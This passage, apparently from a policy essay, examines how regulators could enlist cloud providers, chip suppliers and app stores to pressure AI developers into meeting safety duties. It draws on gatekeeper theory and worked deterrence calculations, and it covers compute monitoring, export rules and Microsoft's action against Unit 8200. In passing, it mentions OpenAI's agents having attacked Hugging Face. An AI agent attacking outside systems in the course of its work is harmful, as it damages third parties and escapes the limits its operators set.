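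The third condition is the hardest to meet. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), Kraakman concluded that gatekeeping against deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can find someone else to deal with.

As Zittrain explains, Kraakman also distinguished three roles for third parties. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone steers a client's behaviour from inside a long relationship. Whistleblowing alone does little to help a regulator whose fines are tiny, because it raises the chance of a penalty that the developer can easily afford.

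### Van Loo's enforcer-firms

Kraakman wrote mainly about lawyers and accountants, who are paid by the companies they watch. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a stronger type of enforcer. American agencies have ordered some of the country's largest companies to police the firms they do business with. BP has to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and American Express has to monitor independent debt collectors for deceptive practices. These "enforcer-firms" must write rules into their contracts, keep a right to inspect, and put pressure on a partner that breaks them.

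Facebook has been on both sides of such an arrangement. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered it to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to certify them, and Facebook could then hire a different auditor. Facebook has much more leverage when it polices the companies that make apps for its platform, because losing access to its users could ruin them.

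Whether a third party will press a developer therefore depends partly on which of them needs the other's business. AI developers pay their suppliers and insurers, so those companies are in something like the auditor's position. Large customers and distributors are closer to Facebook's position. But a supplier of something scarce can risk offending a developer that can't buy it elsewhere.

Van Loo sees the main advantages of enforcer-firms as their existing knowledge of their partners and their staff. Goldman Sachs employed about 950 people in compliance in 2016, while the federal consumer-finance agency had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large banks. The disadvantage is that enforcement can be just for show. In one FTC case, a health-care company sent a telemarketer written reprimands, and its representative then explained that he had to "cover all bases so nobody can say that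 I never told them".

Van Loo conceded that nobody had tested how well the largest firms regulate others. Public inspection had at least some supporting evidence, including a study in which more frequent federal inspections reduced factories' air pollution by about 3%.

### Five questions to ask about a third party

Kraakman's and Van Loo's work, together with Ayres and Braithwaite's insistence that a regulator should escalate in steps and be able to come back down, suggests five questions:

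1. Does the developer depend on this party?
2. Can the party see the misconduct?
3. Can the developer replace it?
4. Does it gain or lose by acting?
5. Can it grade its pressure and reverse it?

The developer has to **depend** on the third party at the time of the misconduct. A distributor that is vital to a finished product may be irrelevant to an experiment inside the developer's own offices. Technology can also remove the dependence. Zittrain describes how Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on how people obtained and used such software. The newest networks often had no central service that anyone could shut down.

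A third party that supplies something essential may still know little about how the developer behaves. An electricity company knows how much power a developer uses, but not whether its engineers skipped a safety test. Van Loo thinks enforcer-firms are best at policing conduct that is already part of their dealings with the partner. But the partner may hide even that conduct from a firm that could become a competitor. He notes that Amazon has a reputation for studying the businesses it hires and then doing their work itself. An AI developer has the same worry about a supplier that trains its own models. For many safety duties, the regulator will probably have to establish the breach and pass its findings to the third party.

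A developer may need a service but still be able to **replace** the firm that provides it. For example, the law may require a developer to have an auditor, but it may have a dozen to choose from. Van Loo observes that an enforcer-firm's main sanction is to stop doing business with the partner, which hurts much less if the partner has many other clients.

On **gain and loss**, gatekeeper theory assumes that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent (Laidlaw 2010, *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*). But companies that sell to an AI developer often do benefit, because a developer that releases models sooner buys more from them, and some also own shares in the developer. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that legally responsible gatekeepers may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Eckstein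 and Shapira find that outside compliance advisers rarely face lawsuits even after huge failures, and that the executives who hire them don't necessarily want them to interfere.

The last question is what **lever** the third party has, meaning what it can withhold, price or make conditional. A third party that can only end the relationship will hesitate to do so over a late incident report, and the developer knows this. Kraakman's chaperone has more options than his bouncer. A supplier with a suitable contract could demand an audit, then refuse new orders, then suspend one service, and restore everything once the developer has fixed the problem.

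### Ways to enrol a third party

Van Loo sorts private enforcement by whether it happens independently, is encouraged by the government, or is required by it. A bank acts independently, for example, when it inspects land that secures a loan because toxic waste would reduce the land's value. A regulator has five ways to get a third party to act, which range roughly from the least compulsion to the most.

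The mildest way to get a third party to act is to publish information, as the British nursing-home inspectors did. The American government required airlines to release their fares and flight times, and travel websites such as Expedia used the data to help people compare flights, although no law required them to. Publishing information works when the third party already has a reason to act and lacks only the facts.

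A regulator can also simply ask, as officials did with the companies in Tusikov's study. Asking takes little time or effort, but a company is unlikely to give up a large customer as a favour. If the company agrees because the official could hurt it in some other way, the request was really a threat, and constitutional limits on such threats may apply.

Rewards, such as an insider's share of the money recovered in a *qui tam* suit, give third parties an explicit incentive to act. Federal sentencing guidelines also offer lower penalties to companies that carry out their own inspections, though Van Loo cites law professor Jennifer Arlen's view that the discount is too small to encourage firms to detect and report offences.

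The threat of liability is stronger, because it makes a third party pay for someone else's misconduct. A drug company liable for its ingredient supplier's violations has a reason to audit the supplier, even though no rule requires an audit. In a separate article on employers' and principals' liability, Van Loo argues that American law still imposes this kind of responsibility, despite a common belief that big companies can escape it by outsourcing.

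Liability can also discourage a company from monitoring its users. In the 1990s two American courts considered defamatory messages on early online services. One found CompuServe not liable because the court mistakenly believed the company couldn't screen what its users uploaded. The other treated Prodigy as a publisher because the company did screen messages. Zittrain recounts that the Prodigy court acknowledged the company might now choose to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996. Kraakman describes the general problem, identified by Arlen, that more monitoring prevents some misconduct but also produces evidence against the firm. He suggests making the firm liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps.

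A legal duty goes furthest by specifying the steps the third party must take, as the agencies did with BP and American Express. It takes longer to create than a request but can apply to every company in a market at once.

### How likely the pressure has to be

An example with invented numbers shows how the five questions fit together. A developer would gain $50 million by skipping a safety duty, perhaps because it could release a model two months early. The state can fine it $1 million and has a 50% chance of doing so. The expected fine is $0.5 million, so a calculating developer skips the duty.

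Now add a supplier whose withdrawal for a year would cost the developer $400 million. Write G for the gain, F for the fine, p for the probability of the fine, L for the loss from withdrawal and w for the probability that the supplier withdraws. The developer complies if

$$pF + wL \ge G, \quad \text{so} \quad w \ge \frac{G-pF}{L} = \frac{50-0.5}{400} \approx 12\%.$$

The supplier doesn't have to be reliable. A one-in-eight chance that it will withdraw is enough, because the loss would be so large.

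Replacement changes this quickly. If the developer can make up a share s of the loss by buying elsewhere, only the rest of the loss deters it. With s at 80%, the remaining loss is $80 million and

$$w \ge \frac{G-pF}{(1-s)L} = \frac{49.5}{80} \approx 62\%.$$

If the developer can replace more than about 88% of the loss, even certain withdrawal won't deter it. The supplier also has to find out about the breach before it can respond. If it would learn of only 40% of such breaches, w can't exceed 40%, which is short of 62% even if the supplier always acts on what it knows.

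Suppose the supplier makes $60 million a year in profit from the developer, and expects inaction to cost it $12 million in penalties, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It won't give up $60 million to avoid losing $12 million. The developer can work this out too, so w is close to zero and the $400 million is irrelevant. Kraakman describes a similar difficulty inside companies, where employees rightly doubt a threat of investigation if carrying it out would hurt the employer. He thinks a duty to take reasonable steps can make the threat credible there too, by making inaction costly.

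A two-month suspension may be a more credible threat than a year-long cutoff, which the supplier won't carry out. If losses on both sides are proportional to time, the suspension costs the supplier $10 million, less than the $12 million cost of inaction. It costs the developer about $67 million if it can't buy elsewhere, so about a 74% chance of suspension could be enough to deter it.

The cost to the supplier would probably be higher, since an angry client may move its business permanently once the suspension ends. But the first days of an interruption may also hurt the developer more than the average day.

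### Enrolling the substitutes together

Suppose the 80% that the developer can replace would come from two rival suppliers. The larger could make up 50% of the loss and the smaller 30%. If the regulator enrols the rivals as well, and all the enrolled suppliers follow a common rule, the required probability falls:

| Suppliers that would refuse together | Loss the developer can't replace | Probability needed to deter |
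|---|---|---|
| First supplier only | $80 million | 62% |
| First supplier and smaller rival | $200 million | 25% |
| First supplier and larger rival | $280 million | 18% |
| All three | $400 million | 12% |

If all three decide separately, each needs about a 29% probability of refusing instead of 12%, because any rival that agrees to sell reduces the loss.

A regulator therefore needs more cooperation from substitutes than from a mixed group of partners such as a bank, an insurer and a newspaper. Each of those partners can hurt the firm by itself, so the regulator needs only one to act. If the partners are three fully interchangeable suppliers, it needs all three. If each of three partners acts independently with a probability of 60%, the chance that at least one acts is 94%, but the chance that all three act is only 22%.

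Auditors and stock exchanges have the same weakness. An auditor who refuses to approve a fraudulent sale of securities may achieve little if the seller can quietly try another auditor. Van Loo points out that in the early 1900s the New York Stock Exchange handled only a fraction of the trades even in New York, since brokers also dealt in offices, in coffee houses and on the street. Its rules couldn't restrain people who traded elsewhere. Reforms gradually brought more of the market under supervision, but no federal law required every broker to register until 1983.

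Hu reaches a similar conclusion about personal data. Someone who wants to misuse it can avoid a careful person by going to a careless one, but can't easily assemble a large dataset if most people refuse.

Andrew Tuch's 2010 article *Multiple Gatekeepers* is about securities deals that involve several professionals, where each one's ability to deter fraud can depend on the others. He suggests reforms that would force them to cooperate. Simply giving several companies the same job can make matters worse, because each may assume that another is watching. Van Loo cites evidence that public agencies with overlapping responsibilities are less likely to act. Rival suppliers who privately agree to boycott a customer may also break competition law. A legal duty on each supplier, with a shared source of information about breaches, avoids most of these problems.

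### When a weak state can move the supplier

In the example, a year's suspension costs the developer $400 million and the supplier $60 million, so each dollar of profit the supplier gives up costs the developer almost $7. A suspension of about 45 days, if certain, would deter the developer and cost the supplier about $7.4 million. The state therefore has to make inaction cost the supplier a little more than $7.4 million. Deterring the developer directly would take an expected fine of $50 million, so a state too weak to impose that may still be able to get the supplier to act.

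This advantage also shrinks as the developer becomes able to make up more of its loss elsewhere. If it can make up 80%, the state needs to threaten the supplier with a loss of about $37 million. Above 85%, the suspension costs the supplier more than the developer, and the state might as well press the developer directly.

A state too weak to press the developer may also be too weak to press the supplier. If it can threaten either company only with the same $1 million fine, at the same one-half probability, the supplier's expected loss is $0.5 million, far below $7.4 million. The real supplier may also be larger than the developer and have better lawyers. This objection is strongest when the two companies share political protection, because a minister who would stop a regulator from punishing a national champion will probably also stop it from punishing the champion's main supplier.

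A government that lacks jurisdiction over a foreign developer may still have full authority over a domestic company that supplies it or distributes its products. Braithwaite has suggested using domestic firms to reach foreign ones in this way. The state may also have other leverage over the supplier, such as a licence or a public contract. Scott points out in *Analysing Regulatory Space* that legal authority, information, wealth and organisational capacity are spread among many public and private bodies, so a regulator that is short of one may have another that the supplier needs.

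The objection is also weaker when the supplier is already close to acting. Suppose the supplier expects to lose $7 million in customers and reputation if it does nothing. An expected fine of $0.5 million, small enough for the developer to ignore, would raise the supplier's expected loss to $7.5 million, just enough to justify the 45-day suspension.

A shortage of staff is a harder problem. Someone has to check that the supplier has done more than send a warning, and an agency that can't inspect developers may not be able to inspect suppliers either. Van Loo thinks the extra work is manageable when the agency already supervises the enforcer-firm for other reasons, but he expects regulators will need to be more involved when the enforcer-firm has little power over its partner.

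## Cloud providers and chip suppliers

An AI developer can't train or run a model without computing power, though it could probably manage for a month without its auditor or its bank. Companies that rent out data centres or supply the chips inside them are therefore the obvious first candidates for a regulator who needs a third party with power over a developer.

### What a developer buys, and from whom

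A developer needs this computing power, or compute, to train a model and then to run it for users, which is called inference. Both training and inference use specialised chips called AI accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that hold tens of thousands of these chips. Such data centres cost so much to build that many developers rent capacity from a cloud provider.

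Few companies sell compute at the scale frontier AI developers need. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received about three-fifths of global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators, although Google and Amazon also design their own, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can host a frontier developer than can offer a bank account. A regulator would therefore need to enlist only a few companies to cover every supplier a developer could switch to.

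The biggest developers have been spreading their orders across several cloud providers. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft, but in November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of capacity from Amazon over seven years. In the same month Anthropic, which already used Amazon and Google, committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. If one provider withdrew, either developer could ask the others for more capacity, but it might have to wait, because providers rarely have ten thousand of the newest chips idle.

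### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It also has basic technical data on how heavily the hardware is used. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to tell training from inference. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, whereas the load from inference rises and falls with users' demand.

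The provider can also estimate how much computation a training run took. Suppose a customer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the customer gets useful work out of 40% of that capacity. The total is

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 6 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}.$$

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings the heaviest duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup>. The provider could use its own records to tell the EU's AI Office that this customer had probably crossed the EU threshold, and to tell California that the customer probably hadn't crossed the state's.

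A cloud provider can't check which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the developer's code and data. Billing records don't reveal any of the breaches that New York's RAISE Act punishes, such as a late incident report. If OpenAI's agents were running on rented chips when they attacked Hugging Face, the provider would have seen a large customer running inference, which is routine.

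Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses hardware to isolate a customer's data even from the provider, will eventually narrow this gap. With further research, it might let a developer prove that it ran a test without revealing anything else. For now, a provider could help detect the secret training of a large model, but not most other breaches.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

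Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They compare these roles to those of airlines, which maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board.

Securing means protecting a developer's models from thieves and saboteurs. Providers already spend heavily on this because customers want it, so it puts no pressure on the developer. It still matters for safety, because someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards.

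Record keeping means storing high-level information about who used how much compute. After an incident, investigators could use these records to trace a group of machines to a real company. The provider would normally hold the records itself and hand them over only when the law required it, although the government might want automatic reports of very large training runs.

A verifier checks who the customer is, whether a job is training or inference, and whether the amount of compute matches what the developer told the regulator, while there is still time to act on the findings. This would partly answer the complaint that the EU relies on what developers declare about themselves.

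As an enforcer, a cloud provider restricts a customer's access to compute. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could refuse to run an unlicensed model, or disable a system that was spreading out of control like a computer worm. Neither California nor New York issues such licences, so a provider there would need some other basis for refusing, such as a regulator's formal finding that the developer had broken the law.

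Under the scheme, the provider takes predefined actions once it identifies a violation. This would help when a provider doesn't want to lose a good customer, because its sales department has less room to argue for another warning if the contract or the law already fixes the response.

### Turning the capacity down

A provider can grade its pressure more finely than almost any other third party. Suppose a regulator finds that a developer has concealed a serious incident, and the provider's contract lets it respond. It could move through these steps:

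1. Warn the developer and set a date for a full report.
2. Refuse new orders for capacity.
3. Cut the capacity available for training by a quarter, then by half.
4. Stop all training, but keep the developer's existing products running.
5. End the contract, with enough notice for the developer's customers to move.

The third step delays the developer by an amount that the provider can roughly calculate. Let *a* be the share of a training run's compute that comes from this provider, *r* the fraction of it that the provider withdraws, and *s* the share of the lost capacity that the developer replaces elsewhere. If training time is inversely proportional to compute, a run planned for T days takes

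$$T' = \frac{T}{1 - ar(1-s)}.$$

For a 90-day run with the cut in force from the first day, this gives:

| Share from this provider | Provider's cut | Share of loss replaced | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | none | 120 days |
| 100% | 50% | none | 180 days |
| 100% | 50% | half | 120 days |
| 40% | 50% | none | 113 days |
| 40% | 100% | none | 150 days |
| 40% | 100% | half | 113 days |

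A developer that skipped a safety duty to release its model two months early would lose three months if its only provider halved the compute it supplied. If the developer bought 40% of its compute from that provider and could replace half of any loss, even a complete cutoff would delay it by only about three weeks.

Cutting a developer's training compute before its inference compute protects users. If a provider shut down inference, hospitals, banks and software firms that rely on the model would suffer within minutes, although they had done nothing wrong. The developer could make up for lost training compute by moving chips from inference, but it would then be choosing to slow the service for its own customers.

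The cut is also reversible, because developers regularly save the state of a training run and can resume from the last saved copy. But holding the chips idle so that service can be restored quickly costs the provider money. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 chip in late November. At that price, a provider holding 10,000 chips idle for 30 days would forgo about $52 million. A provider that rents them to someone else avoids the loss but can't restore the developer's service quickly.

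### The failed know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer rule requires a supplier to verify its customers' identities and to keep or report records about them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed one for cloud providers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that providers would have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could aid malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses.

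The draft rule rested on two executive orders, one from President Trump's first term and one that President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Lu was still describing the rule as a draft that autumn. The rule would have done little about American developers because it covered foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to domestic customers who used as much compute as a frontier developer.

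In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill closer to their proposal. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut off those customers' resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not include these requirements.

Congress meanwhile considered the Remote Access Security Act. Export law clearly covered chips shipped to China, but it was much less clear how it applied to a Chinese company renting time on a chip in another country. The bill would let the Commerce Department control that kind of access. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It must also pass the Senate to become law.

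Customer checks remain mainly in the rules on chip exports. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists them among the conditions that have applied since January 2026 to sales of certain chips to China. These checks establish a customer's nationality and ownership, but not whether it has kept to a safety framework.

### Lu's privacy objection

Lu argues that monitoring compute could violate the US Constitution if the government makes providers inspect customers' work. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but generally not by private companies. But if a provider inspects customers' data only because the government requires it to, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent.

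American courts have often held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. Lu thinks this rule may cover a provider's records of how much compute a customer used, but she doesn't think it covers data the customer has encrypted, especially if only the customer holds the key. The three largest cloud providers all offer encryption and confidential computing, and advertise the privacy these provide.

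She argues that ordering a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption may amount to compelled speech under the First Amendment, which protects speech, because courts have treated computer code as a form of expression. She also criticises the 2024 draft for asking providers to flag models by their capabilities without saying how to judge those capabilities. A provider can't tell from the number of chips whether a model is good at hacking, so it would have to guess or examine the customer's files.

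Heim and colleagues had answered part of this a year earlier. They want providers to use non-confidential information, most of which the providers already hold, and to apply the scheme only to the few companies that buy compute on a frontier scale. Data-protection laws such as the EU's give individuals strong rights but generally give companies much weaker ones. In the US, the Supreme Court upheld record-keeping duties for banks in 1974, which is a helpful precedent.

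Lu accepts that the government can require reports of objective measures such as processing power and training time, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A scheme limited to those measures would probably survive her objections, but it would not let the provider detect a skipped safety test. A regulator that wants more information needs either the developer's agreement or a legal power to inspect the developer directly, like that of the EU's AI Office.

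### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Cloud providers sometimes act against powerful customers. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence agency, for breaking the company's terms of use.

On 6 August the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprints a later *Guardian* report, describes an archive of up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre. Employees and investors were already pressing Microsoft over its work for the Israeli military.

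Microsoft said in May that an earlier review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). After the new allegations, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a formal review and noted that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025).

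In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, Microsoft president Smith says the reviewers relied on the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and similar records, and never opened the customer's files. These records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information about the recordings on Microsoft's machines that the company's privacy commitments prevented it from seeing.

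On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled specified storage and AI subscriptions. It kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. By the standards of responsive regulation, this was a careful sanction because it was limited to the services in question and the customer could reply.

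Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 probably had little effect on the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger 2025) cites Israeli military officials who said that they had backed up the data and that operations were unharmed. The officials had a motive to say this whether or not it was true, but the public review had certainly given the military time to back up the data.

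The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that by May 2026 the ministry's technology units had moved large parts of their cloud computing from Microsoft to Amazon and Google. Those two companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel specifically to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. The digital-rights group EFF had asked both about their human-rights commitments and received no substantive reply.

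*Globes* also reported that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. Local staff who depend on a big account may not want to look closely at it, so a regulator that has the cooperation of a provider's head office may not have that of the staff who deal with the customer.

An AI developer would find it harder to leave its cloud provider than Unit 8200 did, because a training run needs thousands of suitable chips at the same time, while Unit 8200's recordings needed only storage, which is widely available. A developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's may also have to rework its software. But responsive regulation calls for plenty of warnings, and each one gives the developer time to look for another provider. A provider that follows it carefully may therefore lose its power over the developer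 before it reaches the severe steps, unless its rivals have agreed to apply the same rule.

### From the chip designer to the data centre

Chip suppliers can reach developers that don't rent from a cloud provider, but usually through several other companies. Nvidia designs a chip and pays TSMC to make it. A server manufacturer builds the chip into a machine, which a reseller may sell to a data-centre operator. The operator may then rent the machine to a customer that has never dealt with Nvidia. The Business Times, citing the *New York Times*, reports that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL.

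The US government tries to control this chain with export licences, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues. Some licence requirements depend on the destination, and others on the user or the intended use. Any seller in the chain that knows of a restricted use is legally required to get a licence or refuse the sale.

The licensing duty has changed often. Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. It then began to consider licences for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. On 31 May it published guidance that supplying chips to companies headquartered in China requires a licence anywhere outside the United States. Quartz (2026) reports that this requirement dated from 2023, and that the issue was whether Chinese companies had been obtaining advanced chips through operations in countries such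 as Malaysia.

Some buyers lie. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Prosecutors alleged that others in the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

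Nobody knows how many chips reach China this way. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is a sign of how little sellers and officials know about where chips go after they are sold.

### Why control weakens after the sale

A cloud provider can reduce a customer's service at short notice, but chips keep working after the seller has been paid. The seller can still refuse repairs, software updates or the next order, though none of these stops a training run already under way.

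BIS (2026) accepted this limit in its May guidance, saying that "bona fide operators" of data centres who were otherwise following the rules didn't have to stop using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted that the guidance doesn't define "bona fide operators". An operator could therefore argue that it had acted in good faith and keep using the chips.

Refusing to supply future chips still hurts a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but slowly. If its rivals double their compute every year and it can't add any, it will have half as much as they do after one year and a quarter as much after two. A company that expects to release an important model in three months may well accept that.

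Some members of Congress want chips to report their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way of verifying where exported chips are. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, at speed *c*, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* between them is at most

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}.$$

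Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. If a chip that should be in southern Malaysia responds in 3 milliseconds, it is within 450 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shenzhen. A slow response proves less, because a poor connection can also cause it.

Location checks would make physical smuggling riskier without requiring anyone to read customers' data. But they can't show who is using a chip, and a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia that has never left its registered address. Nvidia has objected strongly to building remote "kill switches" into chips, which would go much further than reporting a location, arguing that hackers could exploit them.

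### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS addressed that kind of renting in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The rule works through the supply of chips instead of regulating the rental contract. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For one chip, this measure is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the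 length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 760 \text{ H200 chips}.$$

That is a small fraction of the tens of thousands in a large data centre. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centres as one.

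The drafters also tried to keep some control over chips after the sale. An operator that bought chips for a permitted customer may need a licence to serve a Chinese customer above the threshold later, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions", so the main threat to them is still the loss of future shipments.

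Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, because the US government considers diversion more likely there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

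Data-centre operators seem to have reacted quickly. Within about a week, The Business Times reported that Asian operators were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of a B300 chip had fallen by 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 an hour. One would expect a fall if operators were trying to fill space that Chinese companies had been renting, though prices move for many reasons.

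The same newspaper reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. In the formula for a slowed training run, doubling the time corresponds to losing half the compute. The newspaper attributed the forecast to unnamed people, and the complete cutoff hasn't happened.

Limited compute is also just one cause of delay. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its schedule for a new model partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Meanwhile, Z.AI released an improved version of a smaller model, which it says performs as well as much larger ones. Better engineering can sometimes partly make up for a shortage of chips.

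Moonshot's forecast is nevertheless the best recent evidence that a third party could seriously slow a large developer by refusing to supply compute, but it is weak evidence that the refusal would make the developer safer. The rule applies to Moonshot because of where it is headquartered, so publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents promptly would not exempt the company or move it back down the enforcement pyramid.

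### Developers with their own data centres

Google and Meta run their own data centres, and xAI built one in Memphis to train its models. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal use of compute, so that a developer can't avoid them by supplying its own. That would work for record keeping, because an inspector can check records, but not for enforcement, because Meta's data-centre division won't cut off Meta's AI researchers when a regulator asks.

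Developers that rent computing power can reduce their dependence on any one provider by splitting the work. Google had already trained a model across several of its own data centres when Heim and colleagues described large training runs in 2024 as needing chips in one place. Microsoft has since linked sites in different states to train models across them. Splitting one run between rival providers is harder, because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data over connections that the rivals would have to build together. A developer can more easily train with one provider and serve its users from another, and a regulator would then need to know which provider to approach.

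Suppliers also have a strong interest in selling. Some cloud providers own shares in the developers they serve, and chip companies have campaigned against controls on their customers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Nvidia attacked it publicly, and in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced it wouldn't enforce the rule. A company that fights legal limits on its sales is unlikely to accept voluntary ones at a state official's request.

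Export law doesn't help a state official press a domestic developer either. It can stop Nvidia from supplying Moonshot through Malaysia, but it doesn't give California a say over chips that Nvidia sells to Meta in the United States. Google is even harder to reach because it runs its own data centres and designs many of its own chips. The main outside company it needs for those chips is TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that is unlikely to turn away one of its largest customers for filing an incident report late in California.

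## App stores and payment companies

Even a developer with its own chips and data centres reaches phone users mostly through Apple's App Store and Google Play, which can reject an app, remove it or stop it from taking payments. Since 2025 regulators have repeatedly asked the two stores to use these powers against AI apps, with very uneven results.

### How a store controls an app

A developer sends each new version of an app to the store, where reviewers and automated checks compare it with the store's rules. They see less of an AI app than of most others because the model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change what a chatbot will write or draw without sending the store anything. Apple and Google also rely on the developer's own description of an app to set its age rating, according to Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to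 Access Nudify* (2026).

An app store normally collects the money when users buy a subscription or digital goods inside an app, and keeps a commission, usually between 15% and 30%. Courts and new laws have loosened this arrangement in the United States and Europe, and a developer can often sell the same subscription on its website. Because the store handles payments inside the app, it can easily cut off that income to the developer, but it would lose its commission by doing so.

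A store that finds a breach can increase the pressure in steps:

| Step | New downloads | Copies already on phones | Developer's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an update | The old version stays available | Keep working | Unaffected |
| Remove the app in one country | Stop in that country | Keep working without updates | Unaffected |
| Close the developer's account | Stop everywhere, for all its apps | Usually keep working | Unaffected |
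| Disable installed copies | Stop | Stop working | Unaffected |

Apple and Google generally keep the last step for malware. Removal therefore hurts a developer slowly. Suppose 4% of users delete the app or lose it with an old phone each month, and nobody can download it again. The share *S* of installed copies left after *t* months is

$$S = (1 - 0.04)^t,$$

which is 88% after three months and 61% after a year. Many of the lost users will simply open the website. Android users can also install apps from outside Google Play, and since 2024 EU law has made Apple allow rival stores on iPhones.

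A frontier developer also sells access to businesses, which connect their own software to its models without going through a store. Store reviewers learn nothing about experiments on unreleased models. The stores are best placed to act on harm that users suffer or cause through the app itself, such as careless handling of user data or abusive images.

### DeepSeek in Berlin

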